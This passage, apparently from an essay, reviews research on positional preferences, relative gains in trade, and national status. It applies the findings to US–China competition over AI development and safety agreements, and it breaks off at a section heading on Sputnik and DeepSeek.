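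Frank compares this to an arms race. Two rival countries divide their money between weapons and everything else. Being a little poorer than the rival is unpleasant, but a country that is less well armed could lose its independence, so both overspend on weapons and neither becomes safer. Frank also believes that spending by the rich has raised the standard for everyone below them in the United States, where the median new house grew from less than 1,600 square feet in 1980 to more than 2,100 in 2001. Frank says this increase was more than twice what traditional economic theories predict.

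Some economists dislike such models because they seem to give weight to envy. Frank replies that the races would continue without it. Parents who spend less on housing than their neighbours may have to send their children to a worse school, even if they don't envy the neighbours at all. Similarly, a country that arms because it fears an invasion has an instrumental concern for position and may take no pleasure in being ahead. Since either motive can produce the same spending race, an arms race is poor evidence that a government wants rank for its own sake.

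### Whether the answers mean what they seem to

Some economists doubt that people really prefer being ahead to being better off. Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, ran their own extensive surveys and found that the answers depended on how they structured the questions and how much respondents knew. They also argue that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than rank.

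Survey respondents who choose between hypothetical worlds lose no money if they pick one they don't actually prefer. *Positionality of Income* (Keshwani, 2013) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether this makes their answers unreliable. Greene and Nelson object that respondents have no incentive to think carefully. Defenders, following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, reply that respondents also have no reason to disguise what they want.

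Envy is embarrassing, so people may not admit that they want to be ahead of others. *Levels and Subjects* (Mageli, 2021) surveyed 1,119 Americans and asked a randomly chosen half to answer for an imagined grandchild, for whom people can be competitive without looking envious. Of those choosing for themselves, 39 per cent gave positional answers about income, compared with 46 per cent of those choosing for a grandchild. Asking people to choose for themselves may therefore understate the preference, although people may also simply be more ambitious for their grandchildren.

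There is also some evidence from behaviour. Frank cites a finding by the economists David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite that a woman was 16 to 25 per cent more likely than others to look for paid work if her sister's husband earned more than her own. Taking a job is a much more serious decision than answering a survey. In the German study, Behringer and colleagues separately asked people how often they compare themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose the positional world on every subject except debt, a link that would be hard to explain if the answers were careless.

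The wording of the question affects how often people give the positional answer, but it doesn't eliminate the preference. When Mageli multiplied all the incomes in the question by four, the probability of a positional answer rose by about nine percentage points. Respondents may also make assumptions that the question doesn't state. Keshwani describes Pingle and Mitchell's objection that Solnick and Hemenway never said why incomes differed between the worlds. Someone who assumed that higher pay meant longer hours might have chosen the poorer world for its free time.

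Others might reason that $100,000 buys less where everyone else earns $200,000. Solnick and Hemenway tried to rule this out by stating that prices are the same in both worlds, as later surveys do. But even at fixed prices, not everybody can have the house next to the best school. A respondent who picks the world where she earns more than her neighbours so that she can outbid them for that house wants position for what it gets her, but researchers using the two-worlds question still count her as positional.

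A preference for fairness is harder to separate from a preference for being ahead. Hemenway's five-year-old son once came home from a party where he had received three small gifts and his friend five, and complained that it wasn't fair. He would have preferred one each. An adult who felt the same way might choose $50,000 in Solnick and Hemenway's income question because it leaves a gap of $25,000 between people instead of $100,000. *Is the positional bias an artefact?* (Celse, 2012) tested this by adding an option in which everyone has the same, and most people chose it.

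Mageli's larger survey also offered the equal world, but with a different result. On income, 43 per cent still chose to be ahead, while 32 per cent chose the larger amount and 25 per cent equality. In one version of the question, respondents could earn $1,700 a month while others earned $1,400, or earn $1,700 while others earned the same. Those who chose the first option gained only the lead. Their choice is about as clear a sign of a positional preference as a survey can give, and it is hard to explain as a concern for fairness.

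The next table compares three surveys on income. The third column, calculated with the formula above, gives the lowest degree of positionality at which someone would prefer the positional world to the one with the larger amount.

| Survey | Extra option | Degree needed | Positional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway (1998) | None | 0.29 | 48% |
| Mageli | Equal incomes | 0.33 | 43% |
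| Behringer and colleagues | No preference | 0.25 | 33% |

The samples come from different countries and decades, so the extra options may not explain the differences. Still, between a third and a half of respondents were willing to have less in order to have more than others. That share is too large to be explained by careless answers, but it isn't enough to conclude that people in general prefer rank to prosperity.

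### From personal income to countries and AI

None of these studies asked about countries or AI, so applying them to the AI race is an inference. It is doubtful partly because people compare themselves mostly with those nearby. Frank argues that we evolved to do this because falling behind a local rival could be fatal, while the wealth of distant strangers hardly mattered. An American might therefore be very bothered by her brother-in-law's bigger house but not care that a Chinese company has a better language model.

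But there are also reasons to expect stronger positional preferences about countries than about salaries. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents were more positional about public goods than private ones, and a country's technology is more like a public good than a salary is. People also gave more positional answers on behalf of a child or grandchild, and a voter who wants her country to win is also choosing for others. Most importantly, the income question asks people to give up half their salary to be ahead of others, whereas a voter who demands national leadership pays only a small share of the cost and may never see the bill. Political scientists have studied relative gains between countries directly, which is better evidence than any analogy with personal income.

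If citizens were divided like the Costa Rican students, the agreement between countries A and B would split A's public. The 44 per cent with a degree below 0.1 would accept it almost regardless of B's share. The 31 per cent at the top of the scale would reject it, even if the benefits to both countries doubled. A poll reporting that A's citizens were slightly in favour on average would not show this split.

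The findings on safety may transfer more easily to AI. An AI disaster is a bad, like potholes or debt, and people seem to judge bads largely by how much they themselves suffer. None of these studies included a two-worlds question about AI disasters, but one could offer the following choice. In the first world, the United States has a 2 per cent chance of an AI disaster at home and China has a 4 per cent chance. In the second, the United States has a 1 per cent chance and China has half of one per cent. By the same arithmetic as in the original income question, only an American with a degree of positionality above 0.29 would choose the first world. If Americans feel about this as Swedes apparently feel about car safety, nearly all of them would take the lower risk and let China be safer still, and a speaker could talk about the danger without mentioning who is ahead.

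This inference has weak points. Dental treatment and car brakes are familiar and personal, while an AI disaster would be neither. Safety from AI is also a public good, and people gave more positional answers about public goods, so the two findings suggest opposite conclusions about it. And voters rarely get to judge safety by itself, because a law that makes companies test their systems may also slow them down, and the power of a country's AI is probably much more positional than its safety.

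The difference between the two goods could also do harm. In Frank's kind of race, a more powerful AI system could take the place of the extra room, and skipped safety tests the place of the lost free time. With the same figures, each country does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had skipped them. People's indifference to rank in safety may make them willing to discuss it without reference to their rivals, but it also makes safety the thing that competing countries are likely to cut.

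## When citizens care whether a rival country gains more

People may care about their country's position for reasons that don't apply to their own. Governments have to consider what a richer country might do, including attack, while people rarely fear an attack from a richer neighbour. Scholars of international relations judge a policy by both absolute and relative gains. A country's absolute gains are what it gets compared with having no policy. Its relative gains are what it gets compared with what another country gets from the same policy. In the agreement between countries A and B, A gains 5 units (from 5 to 10) and B gains 12 (from 3 to 15), so A makes an absolute gain of 5 and a relative loss of 7.

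### Why governments might watch the gap

Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco, leading scholars of the realist school, argue that A's government cannot safely ignore that 7. No world police force protects countries from one another, so each depends on its own strength, and that strength matters only relative to other countries' strength. Waltz concluded that "relative gain is more important than absolute gain", as quoted by Yeung and Quek in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022). The opposing school, the neoliberal institutionalists, replied that governments care mainly about their own results and can cooperate, even without a world police force, if they expect to keep dealing with each other.

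Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), showed that the two schools' apparent disagreement about what governments want could instead reflect differences in the circumstances governments face. A government that cares only about its own results will still worry about a gap in gains if the other side can turn its advantage into force at an acceptable cost, but will otherwise ignore it.

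To see why, suppose A and B also share a sea with oil worth 20 under it, and each holds half. If they went to war, the winner would take the whole sea, and both sides would suffer damage from the fighting. While they are evenly matched, B can expect 10 from a war, minus the damage it suffers. That is less than the 10 it already has, so it stays at peace. Now suppose the agreement makes B strong enough to have a 70% chance of winning. B could then expect 14 from a war, minus the damage.

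If fighting costs each side 6, B expects only 8 from fighting and stays at peace, so A can sign without worrying about the gap. If fighting costs each side 2, B expects 12 and attacks. A would then expect 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 from the sea instead of 10. It would lose 6 to gain 5 from the agreement, so it refuses to sign, even if its citizens have no wish to be ahead of B.

This is an instrumental concern for position. It is easy to mistake for a positional preference, since both make people object when a rival gains more. But a citizen with an instrumental concern should care only about gaps with countries that might fight hers, while one with a positional preference should mind falling behind even a harmless country, though perhaps less than falling behind one she dislikes.

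Some historical evidence fits the instrumental version. Yeung and Quek cite a finding by the political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them. Trade makes a partner richer and so potentially stronger, which gives a country reason to trade more freely with allies than with enemies.

The number of countries may matter too. Suppose country A gains 4 from a deal and country B gains 6. If they are the only two countries, A falls 2 behind B. If there are eight others that gain nothing, A also moves 4 ahead of each of them, and if A refuses the deal, one of the eight might take it instead. For this reason, the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that concern about relative gains usually weakens as the number of countries grows. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International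 System Increases*, objects that this conclusion depends on two unstated assumptions that he considers inaccurate.

The distinction between absolute and relative gains doesn't suit every agreement. When countries divide something fixed, every gain is a relative gain, whatever their governments prefer. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India. The agreement confirmed the existing line, so China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was an added benefit but didn't change the division.

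### When the partner gains more

Citizens may not reason as governments do. Researchers have tested this mainly with trade, where economists expect both sides to gain but politicians talk about winning.

Two early experiments, which Yeung and Quek summarise, found that the partner's identity matters. David Rousseau (2002) asked American students and residents of Virginia about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major ones to another country, varying only the other country's name. People were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of attack can't easily explain why Japan, an American ally, did worse than Russia, so these respondents were probably thinking of economic rivalry as well.

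Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) wrote twelve scenarios that varied who gained more from trade, whether the trading partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans were most eager to restrict trade when their country gained less than a rich enemy. A realist would worry about this combination most, and a sizeable share of the respondents followed realist logic.

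Neither experiment isolated the effect of the gap itself, so Yeung and Quek designed one to do so. In August 2018, during the trade war between the United States and China, they recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. About half read a proposal to remove limits on imports from either China or an unnamed "Country X", and learned that it would make the citizens of both countries better off. A randomly chosen half of this group also learned that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans.

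The remaining respondents read a proposal for import limits that would help Americans and hurt the foreigners. Half of them also read that the foreigners would lose significantly more than Americans would gain. Everyone then rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Extra information | Partner | Support without it | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, but the partner gains more | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
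| Both gain, but the partner gains more | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| The partner loses more than America gains | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| The partner loses more than America gains | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

Fewer Americans favoured removing the limits when they learned that China would gain more than the United States. The share in favour, meaning those who answered 4 or more, fell by about 11 percentage points, but average support stayed above the midpoint of 3. Most people who mind a relative loss still seem to want the absolute gain.

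The drop for Country X was smaller, and chance would produce one that large about 8 per cent of the time. The two drops differ by 0.42, about 1.6 times the standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that people care about the gap mainly when the partner is a rival. People who knew only that both countries would gain already favoured opening trade with China by half a point less than with Country X, and that result is very unlikely to be due to chance. They may have disliked China, or guessed that it would get the better of the deal.

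The contrast between the two partners was clearer among nationalists, whom Yeung and Quek identified by their agreement that people should support their country "even when it is wrong". Foreign-policy hawks and Republicans showed a similar pattern. Even with Republicans excluded, the news that China would gain more cut support from 4.71 to 4.13.

None of this shows why people minded. They may have feared a stronger China, wanted to be ahead of it, or thought the terms were unfair. Yeung and Quek asked everyone to explain their answers but analysed the explanations only for the proposal that would hurt the partner.

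### When the partner loses

People liked the import limits less after learning how badly China would suffer, even during a trade war. If they had wanted only to widen their country's lead, or had feared only Chinese power, they would have liked the limits more.

The written explanations suggest that respondents didn't want to hurt anyone. Those who had read about China's larger losses were 16 percentage points more likely than those who hadn't to mention the welfare of others, and 16 points less likely to give self-interested reasons. One respondent wrote, "I don't want anyone to suffer." Respondents did not mention fear of retaliation, a plausible alternative explanation, more often when the losses were larger. It is harder to rule out that they objected because the world as a whole is worse off when foreigners lose more than Americans gain. A few respondents gave that reason.

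The positional formula used earlier, in which a result is worth *a* − *g* × *b*, cannot reproduce both reactions. It makes every loss to the other side a benefit. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that can. People dislike any gap, but they dislike being behind more than being ahead:

*a* − α × (*b* − *a*) when the other side gets more

*a* − β × (*a* − *b*) when the other side gets less

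Here α is at least as large as β. The table compares four invented results, with *g* set at 0.4, α at 0.6 and β at 0.2.

| What happens | Positional formula | Fehr and Schmidt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| We gain 4, they gain 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| We gain 4, they gain 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| We gain 4, they lose 4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| We gain 4, they lose 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

Both formulas give a lower value when the partner's gain rises from 4 to 8. Only Fehr and Schmidt's also gives a lower value when the partner's loss grows, as happened in the experiment. Someone who values results by Fehr and Schmidt's formula would object to a deal that puts China ahead. She would even give up 1 of her own country's 4 to cut China's gain from 8 to 4, because that raises the result's value from 1.6 to 2.4. But once her own country was ahead, she would not give up any of its gain to push China further behind.

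### A one-sided sense of fairness

People may object to a rival's larger gain simply because they think it unfair. Brutger and Rathbun tested this in *Fair Play?*, an early version of *Fair Share?* (2021). In late 2017 they asked 3,136 Americans about a trade agreement with an unnamed country. Each side would cut its tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 per cent, with the combination chosen at random. Fifty-one per cent supported agreements in which both sides made the same cut. Support differed by only one percentage point when the United States made the smaller cut. When the United States made the larger cut, support was 20 points lower than for equal cuts.

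The size of an equal cut made no clear difference to its popularity. A 30 per cent cut by both sides was about as popular as a 90 per cent cut by both. Respondents rated equal cuts as fairer than cuts that favoured America, but they thought it much worse for America to give up more than for the other country to do so. Brutger and Rathbun call this a myopic sense of fairness, because people see an injustice to themselves more clearly than one to somebody far away.

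In a second experiment, 3,201 people read about an agreement already in force. The text varied which country exported more to the other and whose workers were more productive. Respondents rated balanced trade between equally productive countries as the fairest result. They thought a US surplus was fairer if American workers were more productive, but productivity made no difference to how fair they thought a US deficit was.

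Brutger and Rathbun estimate that judgements of fairness account for about 60 per cent of the difference in support between tariff deals that favour the United States and those that favour its partner. That estimate is less certain than the experimental results, since people who dislike a deal for other reasons may also call it unfair. The results may also differ by race. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026), which describes a new analysis of the 2,674 white and Black respondents, argues that the two groups have different intuitions about fairness in trade because they live in largely separate social networks.

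The partner in these experiments was unnamed and posed no known threat, so security concerns can't explain much of the 20-point drop. If people only wanted to outrank the other side, they would have preferred a favourable deal to an equal one, but the favourable deal was no more popular. Both results fit a wish not to be worse off than the other side.

### Those who would rather see the partner lose

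In an old Eastern European folk tale, God offers a peasant named Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives double. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that Ivan will lose both. Mutz and Kim retell the story in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), where they looked for a milder form of this attitude in Americans' views on trade.

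The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample about their attitudes in October 2013, then ran an experiment with 2,350 of the same people in December. Each person read about a trade policy that would create jobs in both America and the other country, create them in America and destroy them abroad, or do the reverse. The number of jobs also varied. Respondents rated the policy from 1 to 4.

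Support depended heavily on what happened to American jobs. Even when 1,000 foreigners would gain work for every American who lost it, only 22 per cent were in favour. This alone is not evidence of a positional preference, because someone can value her compatriots far more than foreigners without caring which country is ahead, just as most parents put their own children first without wanting other children to fail.

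The better test compares policies that gain America the same number of jobs but affect foreign jobs differently. Average support was 2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other, a difference well within chance. Yeung and Quek suggest that the appeal of putting America further ahead may have been offset by concern for the foreigners who would lose their jobs.

The average also combined two groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim measured social dominance orientation, the tendency to think that some groups should rank above others. People below the middle of this scale preferred the policy that created jobs in both countries, while people above it preferred the one that led to job losses in the partner country.

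Preferences also varied with beliefs about trade. The half of the sample who had said in October that trade helps employment in partner countries and hurts it in the United States preferred the policy under which America gained and the partner lost. Mutz and Kim describe these respondents' view of trade as zero-sum, but it is specifically the belief that America loses. Fewer than 1 per cent of the sample believed that trade helped America at its partners' expense, and 11 per cent believed that it helped both.

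These results are some of the best evidence that a zero-sum belief and a desire for rank differ. The two measures had almost no correlation (−0.03), and each still predicted people's answers when Mutz and Kim included both in the same analysis. Social dominance was higher among men with little education, while the zero-sum view was more common among older, richer and better-educated people.

The belief may even change what people think they have been offered. Although the texts promised the same American gains, respondents as a whole judged those gains larger when the partner lost jobs. Some people who seemed to reject a deal that was good for both countries may not have believed it was good for America.

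*How Much is One American Worth?* (Mutz and Lee, 2020) compares these Americans with 2,000 Canadians who answered the same questions in 2016. The American survey has the same dates and sample size as Mutz and Kim's, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Only 27 per cent of Canadians thought that trade moved jobs from their country to its partners. On average, Canadians preferred agreements that created jobs on both sides, and so did those who held the zero-sum view.

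Mutz and Lee attribute the difference to Americans' greater enthusiasm for competition. They may be right, but the countries differ in many other ways, and Canada isn't competing to be the world's leading power. In both countries, more empathetic people were less willing to support a policy that eliminated jobs in the partner country, but empathy made no difference when both sides gained. Women are generally less favourable to trade than men, but they supported it more than men did when both sides would gain.

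### How people in China react to American restrictions

The experiments described so far all took place in North America. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three in China between April 2019 and spring 2021, each with about 3,000 internet users. They reminded a randomly chosen group that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked everyone whether China should raise or lower its own. They didn't vary which country would gain more.

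In the first experiment, support for open trade averaged 6.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 among people who got no reminder. Among those who got one, support was about two-thirds of a point lower, and the share who wanted higher barriers was 26 per cent rather than 13. The reminder had a similar effect in July and August 2019, and cut support by 0.91 points in 2021, after President Biden had replaced Trump. The effect was nearly the same whether the text described the American tariffs as aimed mainly at China or at everyone.

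Real events seem to have had a larger effect than reminders. In May 2019, between the first two surveys, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. Among people who received no reminder, support for open trade was about two points lower in the second survey than in the first. Differences in age, education and similar characteristics didn't account for the fall, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because different people answered the two surveys.

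The first two surveys also included an experiment about high technology, which is the closest any of this research comes to AI. People who had just read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to want China to cooperate on technology with foreign firms in general, not only American ones. Steinberg and Tan found that attitudes to trade also hardened towards other countries, and that a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only a small part of the drop in support. They call the rest generalised reciprocity, meaning that people who feel badly treated by one country become less cooperative towards all countries.

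Reciprocity differs from the three motives for opposing an agreement with a rival. A Chinese citizen may believe that both countries can gain, not care about being first and not fear an attack, yet still oppose cooperation because the other country stopped cooperating. She might change her mind if it started again. In the second experiment, a reminder of the rules of the World Trade Organization, which oversees international trade agreements, recovered 0.4 of a point of support. The samples were younger and better educated than China as a whole, but age, income and education made little difference to how people responded.

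### What carries over from trade to AI

The trade experiments suggest that many people dislike coming out behind another country, especially a rival, but most get no pleasure from harming it. A sizeable minority prefer the rival to lose. AI differs from trade in several ways that could make these reactions stronger or weaker.

Trade gains turn into military strength slowly, if at all, while an advantage in AI might add to it directly. Powell's reasoning then implies that a gap in AI should worry people who would not mind the same gap in trade. Security experts disagree about how decisive an AI lead would be, but voters need only think it could be decisive to worry about it. The number of countries also matters. Snidal accepted that relative gains can prevent cooperation between two powers, and AI has two clear leaders. The drop of 0.71 that Yeung and Quek found for China may therefore understate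 how strongly Americans would react if China gained more from an agreement on AI.

Concern for foreigners may also restrain people less when they hear about staying ahead in AI. Yeung and Quek's respondents turned against import limits when they read that Chinese citizens would suffer. A speech about staying ahead in AI rarely mentions anyone who would suffer, so listeners have no reason to feel they are hurting somebody. Restrictions on selling chips to China are more like the import limits, and people might like them less after reading how they harm ordinary Chinese patients or workers. Nobody appears to have tested this.

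All these experiments described changes but not starting positions. Suppose American AI stands at 100 on some scale and Chinese AI at 80, and an agreement would raise them to 110 and 100. China would gain more, but the United States would still be ahead. People who only dislike being behind should accept the agreement, while people who want the largest possible lead should reject it. The trade results can't show which reaction would be more common, because respondents weren't told which country started ahead.

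The most important difference is that safer Chinese laboratories also protect Americans, whereas in the trade experiments China's gains were separate from America's. Suppose an agreement improves safety by 4 points for Americans and 8 points for Chinese citizens, and 3 of the Americans' 4 points come from safer Chinese laboratories. An American who insisted on narrowing the gap by making those laboratories less safe would give up most of her own gain.

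## National status and the judgement of leaders

Voters may approve or reject an agreement on AI, but leaders negotiate it, and they may have their own reasons for wanting their country to be ahead. One is status, a country's rank in the eyes of others. A president who wants the status of leading the world in AI might turn down an agreement that would make the country richer and safer.

### Rank, power and resolve

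Status depends on what other people believe, while power is the ability to get the results one wants, whether or not others know about it. A country that secretly built the world's best AI system would gain power, but no status until others found out. A country can also have status without much power. Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, mention rankings based on environmental or humanitarian work and cite research on Norway's efforts to climb them.

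Dafoe, Renshon and Huth use "reputation" to mean a belief about someone's traits or behaviour. A country has a reputation for resolve if others expect it to stand firm in a crisis. Only one of two rivals can have the higher status, but both can have a reputation for resolve, and one can strengthen its own without weakening the other's.

Leaders often mix concerns about status, reputation and the balance of power. On 24 July 1914, days before the First World War, the Russian foreign minister Sergey Sazonov warned his colleagues that Russia would have to "take second place among the Powers" if it failed to protect Serbia. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon reads this as a sign that Russia's leaders were mostly concerned with status. Jack Levy, in his introduction to a roundtable, believes they feared for Russia's reputation for resolve and for the balance of power. In his report to the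 tsar the next day, Sazonov said little about status and a good deal about the balance of power. President Trump's remark that AI will have no second place is just as hard to interpret.

### Why only one country can be first

Status in the sense of rank is positional by definition, so its degree of positionality is always 1. If every country's AI became twice as good, people everywhere might benefit, but the countries' ranking would stay the same.

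Status can mean membership of a group, such as the great powers, as well as rank. *The Status of Status in World Politics* describes a dispute among researchers over whether status is mainly a country's standing or its membership of such a group. A group can admit a new member without expelling an old one, although membership means less if everyone has it. Levy and a co-author argue that Japan fought China in 1894–95 mainly to win recognition as a great power. A government that wants a place among the leading AI powers is easier to satisfy than one that insists on being first.

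Countries can also seek rank in different fields, so the contest as a whole need not be zero-sum even though each ranking is. Suppose countries A and B compete in language models and robots. A has 7 units of pride at stake in language models and 3 in robots, and B has the reverse. If A comes first in both, A gets 10 and B gets nothing. If each comes first in the field it cares about more, each gets 7, and the total rises from 10 to 14.

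The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko see something like this in Soviet foreign policy in the late 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev's "New Thinking" offered the Soviet Union a way to lead the world in ideas about peace and security while it was behind in wealth and technology. A country gains status this way only if other countries value the new field. Leading in it also doesn't address fear. If A's language models could disable B's defences, having excellent robots would do little to reassure B.

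### The Island Game

Governments sometimes keep fighting a war they are losing, perhaps because they fear looking weak. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) tested whether the fear of losing status has this effect. He compared 77 members of a Harvard programme for senior officials, who took part in autumn 2010, with 64 adults of similar age and education from the Boston area. Most of the officials were high-ranking American civil servants and military officers, and the programme often includes candidates for promotion to general or admiral.

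Each person first wrote a short essay about work. Some, chosen at random, imagined a situation in which they might lose status among their colleagues. Others imagined gaining status or described a typical day. They all then played the Island Game, in which each player began with half an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents each.

On every turn, players could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or spend up to 15 of them trying to take more land. Capturing the whole island would have earned them $200, but Renshon designed the game so that they lost land every turn, and nobody won the prize. Players did best by giving up early, so the money they spent showed how long they persisted in a losing game.

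People who had imagined losing status afterwards felt they had less status and said they valued it more. They also spent more on the game on average, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The effect seems to have depended on power. Powerful and less powerful people spent about the same after writing about a typical day, but after writing about losing status, the less powerful spent more than average and the powerful spent less. The difference was clearest when Renshon measured power by how many people someone had supervised, or by how powerful they felt at work. Simply comparing the officials with the Boston residents gave a weaker result.

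Renshon's summary claims "strong evidence" that fear of losing status impairs decisions. That fits the results for the less powerful participants, but the leaders seem to have resisted the effect. Even this difference is uncertain, because the 141 participants were split among three essays and two groups, with only about two dozen in each combination.

Renshon warns against concluding that leaders are immune to concerns about status. Power is relative, so a leader who thinks the country is in decline may feel weak and be vulnerable to them. If that is right, American officials would be most prone to bad decisions about AI when they believe China is overtaking the United States, even if that belief is wrong.

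The essays also concerned a person's own standing at work, while an official who worries about Chinese AI is thinking about the country's standing. Renshon assumes that leaders react to both the same way. If they care less about the country's standing than about their own, the experiment overstates the effect.

### Status deficits and war

A country has a status deficit when others give it less status than it thinks it deserves. Earlier researchers measured status by things like the number of foreign diplomats a country received or its success at the Olympics. *Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016) used a new measure based on countries' positions in an international network. In the historical data, countries with status deficits were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes, and deficits relative to a country's own circle of peers were especially important.

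Renshon also found that countries that started a conflict gained status over the next five and ten years, as did countries that won one. Countries may therefore fight for status out of calculation as well as anger.

These findings are correlations, and a status deficit is hard to separate from power because researchers usually infer the status a country deserves from its strength. Suppose country A ranks second in power and seventh in status, while country B ranks seventh in both. A has a deficit of five places and B has none. If A starts more wars than B, the reason may be resentment, or A may expect to win more often. In the roundtable by Levy and colleagues, Robert Trager raises a similar doubt about Renshon's findings on which countries dissatisfied states choose to attack.

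Even a country that badly wants status may give up an expensive race for it. Before the First World War, Germany was building a fleet to challenge the British navy, as part of a policy that Renshon attributes to a desire for status. In 1911–12, unable to catch up, Germany abandoned the naval race without any agreement and moved resources back to the army. Relations with Britain improved for a while. Levy suggests that Germany in this period could be an example of a great power unwilling to fight for status.

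### Leaders compared with everyone else

If leaders thought quite differently from the public, survey experiments on voters would be of little use in predicting how governments will behave. The evidence is mixed. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more likely than other people to keep investing after a loss and to stick with whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The wording of a choice also strongly affected which risks they would take.

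Renshon's officials, by contrast, did about as well as the Boston residents in ordinary circumstances and perhaps better under threat. The studies used different tasks, but the kind of people tested may also help explain the different results. People who don't give up easily may be more likely to win elections, and politicians may learn that voters punish a change of course. Generals and civil servants face less of that pressure. The distinction matters for AI because elected leaders make the largest decisions, while appointed officials prepare them.

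Findings on other professions are similarly mixed. Renshon cites studies in which company heads were more trusting and trustworthy than students, while professional traders were at least as overconfident as ordinary people. Weather forecasters were not overconfident, perhaps because they soon find out whether they were right. Leaders rarely get such clear feedback about a rival's intentions.

None of these experiments involved asking leaders about AI, so any claim that status drives their decisions about it is an inference from wars, games and other kinds of policy.

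### The perceptual dilemma

Two countries can end up in a race even if neither cares about being first. In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed US senators about the nuclear arms race. The senators said they most wanted both superpowers to disarm, but they thought Soviet leaders most wanted to arm while the United States disarmed. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), Plous also surveyed people who stood in for the Soviet leadership and examined both governments' public statements. He concluded that the Soviet side had the same preference and made the same mistake about the Americans.

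Researchers had usually described the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing Frank's neighbours, who both build an extra room. Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Plous called the arms race a perceptual dilemma instead, because each side misjudged what the other wanted.

The table shows the American view. The first row comes from Plous's findings. The lower rows and the values in brackets are invented to illustrate the dilemma.

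| Preference | What the United States wants | What it thinks the Soviet Union wants |
|---|---|---|
| First | Both disarm (10) | Only the Soviet Union arms (10) |
| Second | Only the United States arms (5) | Both disarm (5) |
| Third | Both arm (2) | Both arm (2) |
| Last | Only the Soviet Union arms (0) | Only the United States arms (0) |

American leaders who believe the right-hand column think Soviet leaders can get 10 instead of 5 by arming if the United States disarms, and 2 instead of 0 if it arms. The Americans therefore expect the Soviet Union to arm, and they arm too, because that gets the United States 2 instead of 0.

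Soviet leaders reason the same way about the Americans. Both sides end up with 2, though both really wanted the result worth 10. Each then sees the other arming and takes this as proof that it was right.

American leaders would need only a little trust in the Soviet Union to prefer disarming. If they put the chance that it will disarm at *p*, disarming is worth 10*p* to them and arming is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so disarming is better if *p* is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust would not help, because arming would be the better choice even for a side that was certain the other would disarm.

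Plous followed this up in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987) with an experiment on how to end such a race. One strategy was to match what the other side did, and the other was to cooperate unconditionally at first and only then start matching. Matching alone kept the competition going, and disarmament initiatives worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This fits the figures above. If both sides start out armed and copy each other, they stay armed. If one disarms first, a rival with the preferences in the left-hand column will want to follow, while a rival with those in the right-hand column will take advantage.

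The suspicion would be correct if both sides strongly wanted status. Under the positional formula from earlier, *a* − *g* × *b*, mutual disarmament is worth 10 − 10*g* to each side. Arming alone is worth 5, since the other side then gets 0. If *g* is above 0.5, each side actually prefers to arm alone, and the perceptual dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Better communication can therefore end a race between leaders who misunderstand each other, but it may not help if both care mainly about being ahead.

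The nuclear arms race may have been more than a misunderstanding. Senators had an obvious motive to tell a researcher that they wanted disarmament, and the evidence about Soviet leaders was indirect. Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners also tended to disagree with Plous. They more often saw a prisoner's dilemma, and many thought both superpowers were aggressive.

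Some more recent evidence supports the idea that fear can cause conflict without greed. In *War or Peace?*, Chinese and Japanese students playing a game made pre-emptive strikes against people of other nationalities mainly because they expected an attack. American students didn't show the predicted difference in how they treated other nationalities. Students in a game are poor substitutes for governments, but their behaviour shows that people may strike first even when they would prefer peace.

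This evidence does not establish that the United States and China are in a perceptual dilemma over AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask leaders in both countries how they rank outcomes such as "both slow down" and "only we go ahead", and how they think the other side ranks them. The finding that people overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are makes it plausible that leaders misjudge the other side's ranking.

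### Sputnik and DeepSeek

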